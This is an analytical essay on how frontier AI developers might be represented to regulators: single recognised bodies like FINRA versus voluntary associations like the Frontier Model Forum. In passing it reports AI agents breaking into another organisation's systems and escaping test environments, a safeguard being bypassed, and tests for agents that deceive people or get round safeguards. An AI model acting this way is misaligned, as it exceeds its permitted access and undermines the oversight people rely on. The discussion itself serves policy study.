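# Should one industry body speak for frontier AI developers to regulators?

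## What an industry body does between companies and a regulator

An industry body is an organisation that companies in one industry set up or fund to act for them jointly. Trade associations are the most familiar kind, but the term also includes organisations that write technical standards, circulate accident reports among competitors or fine their own members. Governments have worked with such bodies in farming, medicine and finance for generations. They now have to decide what role these bodies should have in their dealings with frontier developers, the companies that train artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the limit of current capability.

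Australia is one government facing the choice. On 10 November 2026 it announced that it would write safety and security obligations for frontier AI companies into law and propose a new regulator to enforce them. Companies would have to maintain security controls, manage serious risks from their models, let outsiders evaluate those models and report incidents quickly. According to *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Piper Alderman, the government will use consultation and drafting to decide which companies and models the law would cover.

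Officials drafting the law will need facts that only developers have, such as how long a laboratory takes to notice that an AI agent has escaped its test environment. They will also want comments on the wording from those who would have to comply, and perhaps commitments that hold until the law takes effect. They could get all this from one body that the state recognises as the industry's representative, from several associations, or from each company in turn.

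Few companies develop frontier AI. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI in the United States, Mistral in France, Cohere in Canada, and DeepSeek and Zhipu in China. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, counted twelve companies that had published a policy on severe risks and twenty that had promised to publish one. The number stays small because training a leading model takes very large clusters of specialised chips, and few companies can pay for them or hire the people who know how to use them. A regulator of farms or stockbrokers cannot talk to every firm, so it needs someone to gather their views. A regulator of frontier AI could talk to every developer directly, so any case for an industry body has to rest on something other than the number of firms.

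Governments have so far mostly collected promises company by company. In the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), signatories promised to share details unsuitable for publication with trusted actors, including "their respective home governments or appointed body". That wording allowed for an intermediary, an organisation that carries information, proposals or rules between a regulator and the companies it regulates. Ten AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere, individually signed the Paris call for AI safety and security of November 2026. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* names Google and Meta among those that did not.

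### Five jobs

People who propose an industry body for AI often want it to do several jobs. In *Our mission*, the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit funded by several leading developers, lists best practices, support for standards, research and information sharing. This section takes five jobs separately, because other industries have often given them to different organisations.

One job of an industry body is to speak and negotiate with government on behalf of companies. A body that does this is called a representative body. The Association of the British Pharmaceutical Industry, for example, negotiates with the UK government over what the health service spends on branded medicines. A body that negotiates needs a mandate from its members, since officials gain little from a deal that the members can disown.

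An industry body can also draft codes, which turn a broad legal duty into instructions that an engineer or compliance officer can follow. In Australia, associations of online companies, such as DIGI, have drafted codes on harmful online material, which become enforceable once the eSafety Commissioner, the country's online safety regulator, registers them. Officials turn to the industry because the drafters have to know how the products work. For the same reason, a code may end up requiring what the companies already do.

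An industry body can also share safety information. American nuclear utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island, and it passes lessons from incidents at one plant to the operators of the others. Competitors will share such information only if they trust one another and the body to keep it confidential.

An industry body can also set standards and test companies against them. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes reliability standards for the high-voltage grid and audits the companies that run it. Its counterpart in AI would have to decide, for example, how well a model must resist attempts to extract help with a cyberattack, and then test whether models meet that standard.

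The remaining job is disciplining members. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which US brokerage firms fund, can fine a broker or bar one from the business.

These jobs conflict. A company will describe its near misses much more candidly to a body that cannot punish it than to one that can. A tester has to be independent of the companies whose products it tests, whereas a negotiator has to stay close to the companies it represents to keep their support. Some organisations, including NERC and FINRA, do combine jobs, so the conflicts don't always rule that out. But a reason to give a body one job is not a reason to give it the others, and proposals for AI easily move from one job to another. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body similar to FINRA. TechCentral, in *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*, reported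 that the laboratories would pay for it and at first submit models voluntarily, and that passing its tests could later become a condition of release in the United States. Such a body would test models and might later control their release, but whether it would also speak for the companies that pay for it is a separate question.

### Degrees of official status

Industry bodies also differ in how much official status the state gives them. A voluntary association has none, and companies may join or leave it freely. It can write to ministers and publish recommendations, but ministers can ignore both.

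At the next level up, the body has a right to be heard, because a statute or settled practice requires the regulator to consult it before deciding. The regulator may still reject all of the body's proposals, and may also have to consult many other organisations, including the industry's critics.

Designation goes further, because a regulator or a statute officially names a body to fill a defined role. If only one body in an industry holds that status, it is a recognised single body. *Theories and practices of neocorporatism* (Streeck and Kenworthy, 2005) explains that officials can get nearly the same result without any formal act, by declining to talk to organisations that are below a certain size or cannot show that they represent a majority of the industry. This also gives the association's leaders more power over their members. Members who dislike what their leaders agree to can no longer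 threaten to leave for a rival association, because the government will not listen to it.

An industry body has the most authority when the state delegates to it the power to make rules. A self-regulatory organisation is a private body that makes and enforces rules for its own industry, usually under a public regulator. One example is FINRA, which the Securities and Exchange Commission oversees. NERC is in a similar position, because the federal energy regulator must approve its reliability standards before they become binding in the United States. Both regulators have a public backstop, the power to step in with their own rules or penalties if the private body fails.

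Whether firms must join an industry body is a separate question from the body's status. In some countries of continental Europe, the law requires firms to belong to a chamber of commerce. Elsewhere, joining is legally optional, but firms have little choice if the body controls a licence or an essential service. The same could easily happen in AI. If a government made passing one body's test a condition of sale, a developer that refused to join would still have to follow that body's rules.

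### Pluralism and corporatism

Political scientists have two standard models for these arrangements, developed mostly with trade unions, employers and farmers in mind. In pluralism, any number of groups can form and compete for members and influence, and none holds a special licence from the state. In corporatism, the state recognises or licenses a few bodies, perhaps only one for each industry or profession. It grants each a monopoly on representing its category and in return gets some control over who leads the body and what it demands. Scholars still quote the definitions of Philippe Schmitter, who treated both models as ideal types in *Still the Century of Corporatism?* (1974) and expected no country to fit either exactly.

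Corporatism has a bad name because Mussolini's Italy and Salazar's Portugal both claimed it. Schmitter distinguished two kinds. Under state corporatism, a government creates the representative bodies and keeps them dependent. Under societal corporatism, groups grow strong on their own until officials have little choice but to recognise them, as happened in Sweden, the Netherlands and Switzerland. Recognising an association that AI companies had already built would be societal corporatism. Setting up a body by statute and telling developers to join would be closer to state corporatism, though in a democracy it would lack the repression that accompanied state corporatism in practice. Schmitter also observed that existing participants can limit the number of bodies to keep newcomers out. With AI, that risk deserves at least as much attention as the risk of authoritarian control.

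In exchange for giving an industry body a say in policy, the state can ask it to moderate its members' demands. The best-studied case is wage bargaining in the 1970s. A union that represents most of the workforce has more reason to limit its wage claims than one that represents a single factory, because its own members will bear much more of the price increase that follows a large rise. Governments therefore offered the big, centralised unions tax relief, better pensions and a say in policy in return for moderate wage claims.

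The results were mixed. Streeck and Kenworthy report that the concessions grew more expensive over time and that unions often failed to deliver the restraint they had promised because their members pressed for more. The arrangement was also hard to reproduce in countries with fragmented unions, such as the United Kingdom. Researchers found correlations between coordinated bargaining and good economic performance, but only a handful checked whether wage restraint was the cause. The corporatist record therefore gives some reason to think that a body covering a whole industry will bargain more moderately than a narrow one. It also clearly shows that the body's leaders may be unable to get members to comply.

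Max Weber argued that government through occupational groups presupposes a fairly stable society, because someone has to assign everyone to a category and redraw the categories whenever the economy changes. The category "frontier developer" has this problem because its boundary shifts with every new generation of models. An industry body that represents the frontier accurately today may no longer do so in two years.

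### Private government and its intermediaries

In the 1980s, scholars of corporatism turned from wage deals to the tasks that states hand over to associations. Streeck and Schmitter's *Private interest government* (1985) collected cases from ten Western countries, including advertising self-regulation, the private regulation of accountants and the running of the dairy industry. They use the term for an association that governs its own members' conduct with the state's support.

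Both governments and companies have reasons to want an industry body. The government gets expert information that it could not gather by itself, and companies may accept a rule more readily from their own association than from a civil servant. Companies avoid regulation by officials who might misunderstand the business and make costly mistakes. But Streeck and Kenworthy argue that the government must keep enough capacity of its own to make a threat of direct intervention credible. Without that threat, self-government can decay into capture, in which a regulator or standards body serves the companies it oversees rather than the public. This is a problem for anyone who wants a private body because the government lacks expertise, since a government without expertise cannot threaten intervention very convincingly.

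In the usual picture of regulation, a regulator (R) makes rules for a target (T), such as a company. A more recent model, set out in *Theorizing Regulatory Intermediaries* (Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal, 2017), puts an intermediary (I) between the two (R→I→T). The intermediary explains the rules to the targets, helps them comply or checks that they have, and reports back to the regulator. Targets can still complain to the regulator directly, but much of what the regulator learns comes through the intermediary, which can make the information more useful or tilt it in its own favour.

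Regulators use intermediaries to supply what they lack, which may be staff and access on the ground, specialist knowledge, independence, or credibility with those who must accept a decision. An industry body for frontier AI would offer strong knowledge and access but little independence, because it would belong to the companies being regulated. An association does develop interests of its own, and may defend the industry's reputation against a reckless member, but its money and board still come from the companies. Companies can then capture the regulator indirectly, by influencing the intermediary that influences it. Intermediaries can also press for rules that suit themselves, such as those that create demand for their services.

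Much depends on who picks the intermediary, as *Enriching the RIT Framework* (Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal, 2017) highlights in its lessons for policy. A regulator can dismiss an intermediary it chose itself, but has to accept whichever one the companies choose.

Schmitter and Streeck, in *The organization of business interests*, distinguish two pressures on an association's leaders. The logic of membership pushes them towards what member firms want, and the logic of influence pushes them towards what the state and other institutions will reward. Leaders who follow their members closely can offer officials little beyond a list of demands, while those who defer too much to officials end up running an arm of the government and lose their members' confidence. Official recognition strengthens the logic of influence, so a designated body for AI would probably be easier for a regulator to deal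 with than a voluntary one, but a less faithful guide to what each developer thinks.

### One or several, voluntary or recognised

We can classify most of the available arrangements by two of these distinctions, how many bodies there are and whether the state has given them a role. The grid below does this for some existing bodies and for the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), which Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to launch without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

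| | Voluntary | Recognised by the state |
|---|---|---|
| One body | INPO, for US nuclear operators | NERC, for the US high-voltage grid |
| Several bodies | Frontier Model Forum and the planned SAFA | The associations that draft Australia's online safety codes, each for its own part of the industry |

Every US nuclear operator belongs to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which works alongside the federal nuclear regulator but gets its authority from the operators rather than from a statute. An industry can evidently end up with one body without that body being officially designated.

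There are three competing positions on how frontier AI developers should deal with regulators. The first is that the state should designate a single body and deal with the industry through it, which is the top right of the grid. The second, at the bottom left, prefers several voluntary associations, possibly in a federation where they keep their own members and views but coordinate on shared matters. The third falls outside the grid because it involves no industry body: the regulator hires its own experts and deals with each developer directly. The heads of the laboratories disagree along roughly these lines. Hassabis's standards body leans towards the first position, although it would test models under a board with an independent majority and so would not represent anyone in the ordinary sense. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in June 2026 for a federal agency with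 statutory power to block unsafe models, which would leave the decision with public officials.

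## The case for one body recognised by the state

Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, put forward the best-known plan for a single body on 14 July 2026. He argued in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* that AI companies are in a commercial and geopolitical race, and that their models are improving faster than anyone's understanding of them. He wanted the United States to set up a standards body that would test the most capable models before release. He hoped to have it running before the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*. He has since stopped running Google's AI work and become DeepMind's chair, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026).

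Events in June had made his competitors more receptive. Days after Anthropic launched two models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US commerce secretary put them under export controls because researchers at Amazon had got past one of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic disputed that the flaw was serious but had to switch off both models worldwide overnight. TechCentral reported that Anthropic restored access about two weeks later, after a negotiation that followed no rules or protocol. The administration then pressed OpenAI to limit the launch of its next model. With a standards body, the government could still issue such orders, but officials would have test results before they acted, and developers would know in advance what the tests were.

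### What Hassabis proposed

Under the plan, a company would qualify as a frontier developer based on what its models can do. The standards body would choose benchmarks, which are standard tests of a model's abilities, and set a threshold score. Any model above the threshold would count as "Frontier-class", whatever country it came from and whether or not its developer had published it for others to run. Less capable models, such as those from most start-ups and universities, would be exempt. Because the body would keep updating the benchmarks, the category could change as models improve, which partly addresses Weber's worry about categories that go out of date.

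It would also mean that the body decides which companies it covers, and its existing members have a stake in that decision. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) would give the decision to a government supervisor for this reason. Coverage would start with every company that has a model trained using at least 10^26 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Thomas concedes that this threshold measures the scale of training rather than the model's capability, and would later replace it with a capability test.

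Hassabis's essay proposes a board that includes independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. He told Axios that independent members would hold the majority, that he had winners of the Turing Award (computing's highest prize) in mind, and that industry and government would also have seats. Thomas also wants an independent majority but doubts that eminent scientists are the right people. He would look for political judgment and experience of challenging management, because the board would approve rules and judge disputes, while technical staff drafted the rules and separate enforcement staff carried out the tests and audits.

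The industry would provide most of the body's funding. Hassabis wants a budget large enough for the computing power that large-scale testing needs and for engineers whom the developers would also like to hire. The body would write the test protocols and work with federal agencies and the US National Laboratories on national security. Its tests would cover cyberattacks, biological threats and signs that an AI agent is deceiving people or getting round its safeguards. It would at first develop these tests in consultation with the developers, and later build held-out tests, which developers have not seen and so cannot train a model to pass.

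Tech Trenches' *The AI Regulator Funded by the Labs It Inspects* objects that the developers would pay the examiner and help write its first tests, and that Hassabis sets no date for independent ones. The criticism is fair, because a body that starts with tests the companies helped design will find it awkward to announce a year later that those tests were too easy.

Developers would begin by sharing models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. This step would change little, because the US government had already been pressing them to submit models a month ahead, as ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* noted. The larger change would come later, when the government could require every frontier model to pass before anyone deployed it in the United States. That would happen only once the protocol had proved "effective and robust", and Hassabis does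 not say who would decide that it had. The requirement would also be his only real way to get foreign developers to take part, since they might otherwise see no reason to submit models to an American body.

He adds that the body could coordinate a slowdown among frontier developers if the situation became serious enough, but he gives no trigger, voting rule or penalty. In September the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly endorsed a slower pace, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). Arranging a slowdown is much harder, because an agreement among competitors to hold back their products can break competition law. Dario Amodei therefore asked for a narrow antitrust waiver. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which helps enforce that law, said he was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek exemptions while they lobby for new regulation.

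State recognition would make the most practical difference if developers tried to coordinate a slowdown in AI development. Congress could exempt a recognised body from antitrust law for defined safety purposes and have a public agency oversee its use of the exemption. A voluntary association organising the same slowdown would be asking its members to risk antitrust liability without that protection.

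### Praise and its limits

Endorsements came within a day. Satya Nadella of Microsoft called the essay "an important piece", and Sam Altman of OpenAI called it "a thoughtful proposal", according to Hindustan Times' *'Future is not yet written'*. Elon Musk, whose company xAI did not belong to the Frontier Model Forum, called it "a good starting point for discussions". Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, described the framework as "excellent", according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. The Information listed several investors who also praised it, and said the praise would not achieve much.

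The people praising the plan wanted different things. Altman had proposed an international forum led by the United States, similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which would certify countries as well as companies. Amodei wanted a federal agency with the power from its first day to block a model's release. Musk had committed to a discussion. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reported in September that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards altogether, arguing that each company should answer for its own products. A single body would have to include Meta if Meta's models passed the threshold, so his refusal matters more than further praise from supporters.

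Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the Federal Communications Commission, complained that voluntary compliance produces "only a suggestion, not a standard". He pointed to the international bodies on bank capital and money laundering, which in his view worked because non-compliance carried real penalties. His objection applies to the voluntary stage of the plan, and the compulsory stage would answer it if it ever came. The objection helps explain why the strongest version of this position includes official recognition from the start.

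For a few weeks the US government seemed likely to back such a body. According to Fortune (2026), Bloomberg reported that the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had helped develop a plan for a self-regulatory AI body under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The federal energy regulator oversees NERC, and Thomas mentions further examples in futures trading and horse racing, so Fortune is wrong to say that the SEC is the only federal agency with explicit authority to oversee such bodies. Congress can put a self-regulatory body under any agency it chooses. The White House order that might have set one up for AI then stalled.

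### How FINRA works

Hassabis, Bessent and Thomas all took FINRA as their model. Its authority goes back to the Maloney Act of 1938, now section 15A of the Securities Exchange Act. Congress had created the SEC four years earlier, but many brokers traded outside the stock exchanges, and supervising them directly would have taken a much larger agency. The Act let brokers form a national association, register it with the SEC and police one another under SEC oversight. They formed the National Association of Securities Dealers, which merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange in 2007 to become FINRA.

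To register under Section 15A, an association must be able to enforce its rules, give its members fair representation in choosing directors and share out its fees equitably. Its rules may not fix commissions or discriminate unfairly between customers or brokers. The statute does not limit registration to one association, but no rival has ever registered to do the same job.

Membership was optional at first. From the mid-1960s, the SEC directly regulated brokers who stayed out, until Congress ended that option in 1983. With narrow exceptions, a firm that trades securities with the public now has to join. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms and a $1.3 billion budget funded by industry fees, according to *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026). Tech Trenches, citing FINRA's financial report for 2024, gives operating revenue of $1.62 billion,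 including $958.8 million in regulatory fees from members, and a further $66 million in fines.

To change a rule, FINRA files a proposal with the SEC. A substantial change goes out for public comment and needs the SEC's approval, which often takes a few months. A minor change takes effect at once, and the SEC has 60 days to reverse it. The SEC can also add to or delete FINRA's rules on its own initiative, though Thomas notes that it rarely edits them. Few rules therefore start with the SEC, but FINRA's staff know that it can rewrite any rule they propose.

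FINRA inspects firms and investigates suspected breaches. It can impose fines, order firms to compensate customers, and suspend brokers or bar them permanently. Those it punishes can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and then to a federal court. Some brokers have also gone to court to challenge its powers as a whole. Its board has 12 public governors, who cannot have a material business relationship with a member firm, and 10 governors from the industry.

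Self-regulation by brokers has a mixed record. In 1994 a scandal broke over dealers who had avoided quoting certain share prices to keep their margins wide, and the SEC afterwards made the brokers' association reserve board seats for the public. FINRA created a whistleblower office after it failed to catch Bernard Madoff's fraud. Thomas treats these episodes as lessons that a new body could build in from the start. Tech Trenches cites Andrew Tuch, who teaches law at Washington University and went through six years of FINRA's disciplinary decisions, 2008 to 2013. He found that FINRA had punished only eighteen investment bankers, none of them for advising on a public merger or a registered share offering. Tuch concluded that self-regulation had failed in that part of the industry, though the small number of cases might also mean that the bankers behaved well. His finding should worry anyone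 who wants to copy FINRA for AI, because frontier developers resemble large investment banks more than the small brokerages that make up most of FINRA's membership.

### Why one body, and why membership should be compulsory

Thomas argues for an intermediary because competition puts cautious developers at a disadvantage. This is a better reason than the number of frontier developers, which is too small to justify an intermediary by itself. A company that spends more time on safety tests releases its models later, loses customers, and may then lose the investors who would pay for its next model. Thomas cites Anthropic, which dropped a safety guarantee for new models, saying that one-sided commitments made little sense while competitors were "blazing ahead". He adds that OpenAI responded to the same pressure by spending less time on testing before release.

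If all developers must follow the same rules, Thomas writes, "no lab would face a competitive disadvantage for investing in safety". This is an argument for compulsory membership, because a developer that could leave would be free to undercut the others.

Several competing bodies could bring the problem back in another form. A broker has no alternative to FINRA, but a company that wants to sell shares to the public can choose between stock exchanges, which are also self-regulatory organisations with their own rules. If AI developers could choose their regulator, a developer that disliked a strict testing rule might move to a body without it. Thomas considers a scheme in which companies join competing private regulators and lose legal protection if the government decertifies their regulator. He thinks members of a large body would watch one another closely for fear of losing that protection,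 but members of a very small body would feel much less pressure. Each body would then need a minimum size, which would leave room for only a few bodies among perhaps a dozen developers.

Supporters also argue that much of what a regulator needs to know about training methods and safety tests is proprietary or known only to the people who do the work. Developers could lend research and safety staff to the committees that write the rules. An industry-funded body could also hire its own experts at rates no civil-service pay scale allows. Thomas estimates that a high-quality AI engineer costs roughly $1 million a year.

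Speed matters because a rule written around one generation of models may be obsolete by the next. Under FINRA's procedure, the body could update a benchmark immediately and leave the agency to object afterwards. But Thomas argues that a self-regulatory body has little reason to keep writing rules once it has met its legal duties. He would let the agency demand a rule on a particular subject by a deadline, and write the rule itself if the body's answer was inadequate. The system's speed would then depend partly on how quickly the agency noticed that a rule was missing.

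A single body would also give developers one place to report safety incidents. At present, a company whose AI agent breaks into another organisation's computers may have to answer different questions from several agencies. One body could set a common form and deadline, and compare incidents across companies. If the same kind of failure appeared in three laboratories in one month, it would notice much sooner than any single developer. But companies may withhold information if the body can also suspend their models.

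None of these advantages strictly requires a private body. Congress could let a public agency charge the industry fees, pay market salaries and change its rules quickly. Thomas accepts this but replies that Congress has never given a direct regulator all three powers, although it has repeatedly given them to self-regulatory organisations. The federal agency that supervises national banks already has some of them. It is funded by fees from those banks and pays more than the ordinary civil-service scale, though far less than $1 million. The dispute is therefore about what Congress would be willing to pass, and Thomas's evidence on that point is reasonably good for the United States but much weaker for Australia or Britain.

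### Testing models and speaking for companies

The body Hassabis describes would mainly run tests and set standards. He does not propose that it negotiate with ministers or tell a legislature what developers think of a bill. The arguments about competition and expertise support common binding tests. A government could accept those arguments and still hear from OpenAI, Meta and Mistral separately when it drafts a law.

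In finance, FINRA writes and enforces rules for brokers but does not lobby for them. Trade associations, the largest of which is the Securities Industry and Financial Markets Association, do the lobbying, and they often send the SEC comments criticising FINRA's proposals. So the precedent that supporters cite most often has one rule-maker but several groups that speak for the industry. If FINRA did both jobs, a broker who thought one of its rules was foolish would have to rely on FINRA to argue against it.

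It is also hard to design one board that can both speak for developers and judge them. In April, Thomas proposed that the government recognise the Frontier Model Forum as the self-regulatory organisation and give each member company a seat on its board, alongside independent directors. That board could plausibly say what the industry wanted. In July he proposed instead that members elect a few industry governors and that independent governors outnumber them by two or three, partly to guard against capture. The later board would be better at judging a dispute over a failed safety test but would have a weaker claim to speak for the developers. The same would be true of Hassabis's majority-independent board.

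For a short time in July the industry seemed to have a single spokesman. Semafor's *DeepMind's Hassabis emerges as unifying voice for the AI industry* (2026) suggested that Hassabis had succeeded because he carried less baggage than Altman, Amodei, Musk or Zuckerberg. But he had this role through personal standing. No company had authorised him to make commitments for it, and he could not have secured Meta's agreement. When the White House wanted dates for safety measures under its voluntary AI accord, it met representatives of six companies, including Google and Meta, on 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

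A tester could still be useful when governments consult the industry. It would know which tests developers find hard to run, how long those tests take and which rules several companies disagree with. It could publish this with every proposal it filed, along with the objections of outvoted members. A regulator would learn a good deal from that without giving the body any right to bargain for its members.

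### Olson's argument for a broad organisation

Those who want one body to negotiate for all developers need a different argument, and the best one comes from the American economist Mancur Olson. *The Rise and Decline of Nations* (1982) argues that some interest groups damage their country's economy much more than others because less of the damage falls on their own members.

If a group's members bear a share s of what a policy costs society, they come out ahead as long as that cost is less than 1/s times their gain, so they will support policies up to that limit. Olson's example was a group with one per cent of a country's earning capacity. It bears about one per cent of the cost, so it can profit from a policy that costs society nearly a hundred times what its members gain. A group with a third of the earning capacity would support only policies that cost society up to three times its members'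 gain. Olson called a group like this an encompassing organisation. Governments in the 1970s relied on the same reasoning when they sought wage restraint from the largest unions.

The argument carries over to AI most easily where one developer's accident harms the others. Suppose one of five equal-sized developers can save $100 million by skipping a safety test, but doing so raises the industry's expected losses by $300 million, because an accident would frighten customers and bring restrictions on everyone. The five share those losses equally, at $60 million each, so any one developer gains $40 million by skipping the test. If all five skip it, each saves $100 million but loses $300 million. A body that negotiates for all five would weigh the whole $300 million loss against the $100 million saving and ask the regulator to make the test compulsory.

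Something like this happened in the summer of 2026, when the government acted against Anthropic's models and OpenAI soon faced pressure over its own. OpenAI had good reason to want Anthropic to be careful. So a body that covers every developer should be more willing than any one of them to accept rules that protect the industry's reputation, and less inclined to ask for an exemption that helps one member at the others' expense.

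But Olson's share s is a share of society, and a body that includes every frontier developer still represents a very small part of it. If, in the example, skipping the test still saved $100 million but raised the industry's expected losses by only $50 million and the expected harm to the public by $2 billion, the combined body would gain $50 million each time a member skipped the test. It would therefore lobby against the requirement as readily as any single company would. Its members would bear only about two per cent of the total harm, which makes it a narrow interest group by Olson's measure.

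The gap is widest for the risks that worry governments most. A company cannot lose more than it owns, so after a catastrophe it would go bankrupt with most of the damage unpaid. Thomas himself makes this point to explain why lawsuits will not deter developers enough, and it applies equally to an association of developers.

Wage bargaining offers a further warning. In *Bargaining Structure, Corporatism and Macroeconomic Performance* (1988), Lars Calmfors and John Driffill compared industrial countries and found the worst economic results where unions bargained for a whole industry. A union in a single firm has to worry that higher prices will send customers to competitors, and a national union bears much of the inflation it causes. An industry-wide union can raise costs across its sector and leave the rest of the country to pay. Later studies have given this pattern only mixed support, but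 a body for all frontier developers would operate at the level where Calmfors and Driffill expected the worst results. It would have no rival to contradict it before the regulator and would not bear most of the harm it caused.

Supporters can reasonably reply that a single body should be compared with the same companies acting separately. It clearly does better in the first version of the example and no worse in the second. This argument does not depend on developers bearing the public's losses. The supervisor is responsible for addressing the public's share of the harm, which is why Thomas wants an agency that can reject the body's rules, write its own and act directly against a developer. Independent governors can also press for precautions that the companies would not choose for themselves.

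The reply holds best for accidents that everyone can see, such as an agent breaking into a government website, because the whole industry then loses trust. But if a dangerous capability has not yet caused an accident, or if only a few insiders know about a failure, developers may share an interest in keeping it quiet, and a body that speaks for all of them can do that more effectively than five rivals can. Independent governors could object, but the more they outnumber the companies' representatives, the less a regulator can treat the body's position as the developers' own. The supervisor would also have to recognise for itself when the body had asked for too little, because the body would have an interest in safety only to the extent that the industry itself stood to lose.

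## The case for voluntary associations

If one body speaks for every developer, a regulator learns of a disagreement inside the industry only when that body reports it. With several voluntary associations, the regulator can compare their submissions and ask why they differ. A developer can join the associations that suit it, leave one whose positions it dislikes, and write to ministers directly at any time.

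Because members can leave, an association's leaders have to consult them before conceding anything. This helps a regulator who wants to know what developers think, but a voluntary association is less helpful to one who wants a promise from the whole industry, because the company most likely to break the promise is also the most likely to leave.

Compulsory membership can also make a company fund lobbying against its own views. A single representative would have to choose between Amodei's proposed federal agency and Zuckerberg's objection to any common standards, or say something too vague to be useful. Many American states require lawyers to join the state bar to practise, and lawyers have taken a similar complaint to court. In *Keller v. State Bar of California* (1990), the Supreme Court held that a bar could not spend compulsory fees on political causes unrelated to regulating lawyers or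 improving legal services. Congress could probably make developers fund a testing body, but a body that spent their fees on general lobbying would invite the same challenge.

Separate associations can also specialise, which reduces conflicts between the different jobs an industry body does. A developer could report a near miss in confidence to one association, while another that never sees the report certifies the auditors who inspect the developer.

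Finally, a few companies can start an association without waiting for a legislature, as soon as they agree on its purpose and find the money. Australia, by contrast, still has to draft its law.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, published a version of this case in October. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londoño (2026) argued that a voluntary safety accord six companies had signed at the White House on 29 September charted a path towards self-regulation. He called it "in many ways a positive step", but added that other questions about governing frontier AI remained unanswered. In August he had been harsher about an earlier voluntary framework for testing models, which the White House had kept private. According to the Cato Institute's *Cato’s Londoño*, that framework would not reassure anyone. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping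 its AI rulebook private*, reported that smaller laboratories were also unhappy about the secrecy.

Londoño's two judgements fit together if publication matters more for voluntary promises than for legal duties. An inspector can enforce a confidential rule. If there is no inspector, customers, journalists and competitors have to notice when a company breaks its word, and they can't do that without seeing what it promised.

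### The Frontier Model Forum

Voluntary cooperation among frontier developers began with the Frontier Model Forum. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced it on 26 July 2023 and pledged to share best practices with one another, lawmakers and researchers, according to The Star's *Tech giants form AI group focused on ensuring safety* (2023). Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, when the Forum described itself as the only industry-supported body dedicated to the safety of frontier models. It had the same six members at the end of 2025.

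According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page, a company that wants to join must prove that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale, show a commitment to safety, and be willing to contribute to the Forum's work. The evidence for the second condition is documents, safety reviews and published research. These conditions are reasonable for a club of experts but would be odd for a body that had to speak for the whole industry, since a developer with a poor safety record is the one a regulator most needs to hear from.

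Member companies fund the Frontier Model Forum. When they founded it, they said that an executive board would lead it and that an advisory board with a wider range of backgrounds would help set its priorities. The Forum's *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025) names a representative for each company. Anthropic's is its head of global affairs, Google DeepMind's is its head of frontier policy and public affairs, Meta's is its director of AI policy and governance, and Microsoft's is its chief responsible AI officer. Most of these people deal with governments for a living, though the Forum's work is mainly technical.

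In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an information-sharing agreement that the Forum called the first of its kind. It covers exploitable weaknesses in models, threats such as attempts to steal or manipulate models, and new capabilities that could cause serious harm. The Forum published a progress update in February 2026. It also began a series of technical reports in April 2025 on developers' policies for testing for severe risks and responding to them. It makes research grants through its AI Safety Fund, which started with more than $10 million from member companies and several philanthropists.

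Outsiders cannot easily judge how well the sharing works, because members share in confidence. The agreement was more than a year old when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. Members may have warned one another about similar behaviour before then, and the warnings may have prevented other incidents. A regulator who relied on the Forum for safety information would need some access to what members share through it.

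When the four founders announced the Forum, an OpenAI spokesperson said it would not lobby governments. It does deal with officials, and it joined the consortium of outside organisations that advised the US government's AI safety institute. But explaining how to test a model for dangerous biological knowledge is different from telling a minister which clause of a bill the industry can't accept.

A regulator can't treat the Forum's reports as the industry's position on legislation, because its members have not authorised it to take one. If a government designated the Forum as the industry's voice, the members would have to turn it into a different organisation, and its engineers might then have to defend a bargaining position when they discuss test results. The Forum would also struggle to find a common position, as the companies' other political spending shows.

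### Who lobbies for the developers

Several trade associations already lobby for frontier AI developers. Amazon, Google and Meta belong to the Computer & Communications Industry Association and to NetChoice, both of which oppose many technology bills and sometimes challenge state laws in court. The Business Software Alliance lobbies for Microsoft and other software firms, and TechNet works in Washington and state capitals. In Europe, techUK and DigitalEurope do similar work. All of them represent many companies that have never trained a frontier model, so their views on AI reflect the interests of companies that buy models as well as those that build them. The developers also employ their own lobbyists.

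Members of the Forum, or their senior executives, have funded opposing sides of the debate over AI regulation. Leading the Future, a network of political action committees, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its donors included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and, in a personal capacity, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It supports candidates who want light national rules instead of differing state laws. Meta set up its own political committees. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which backs candidates who favour stronger safeguards.

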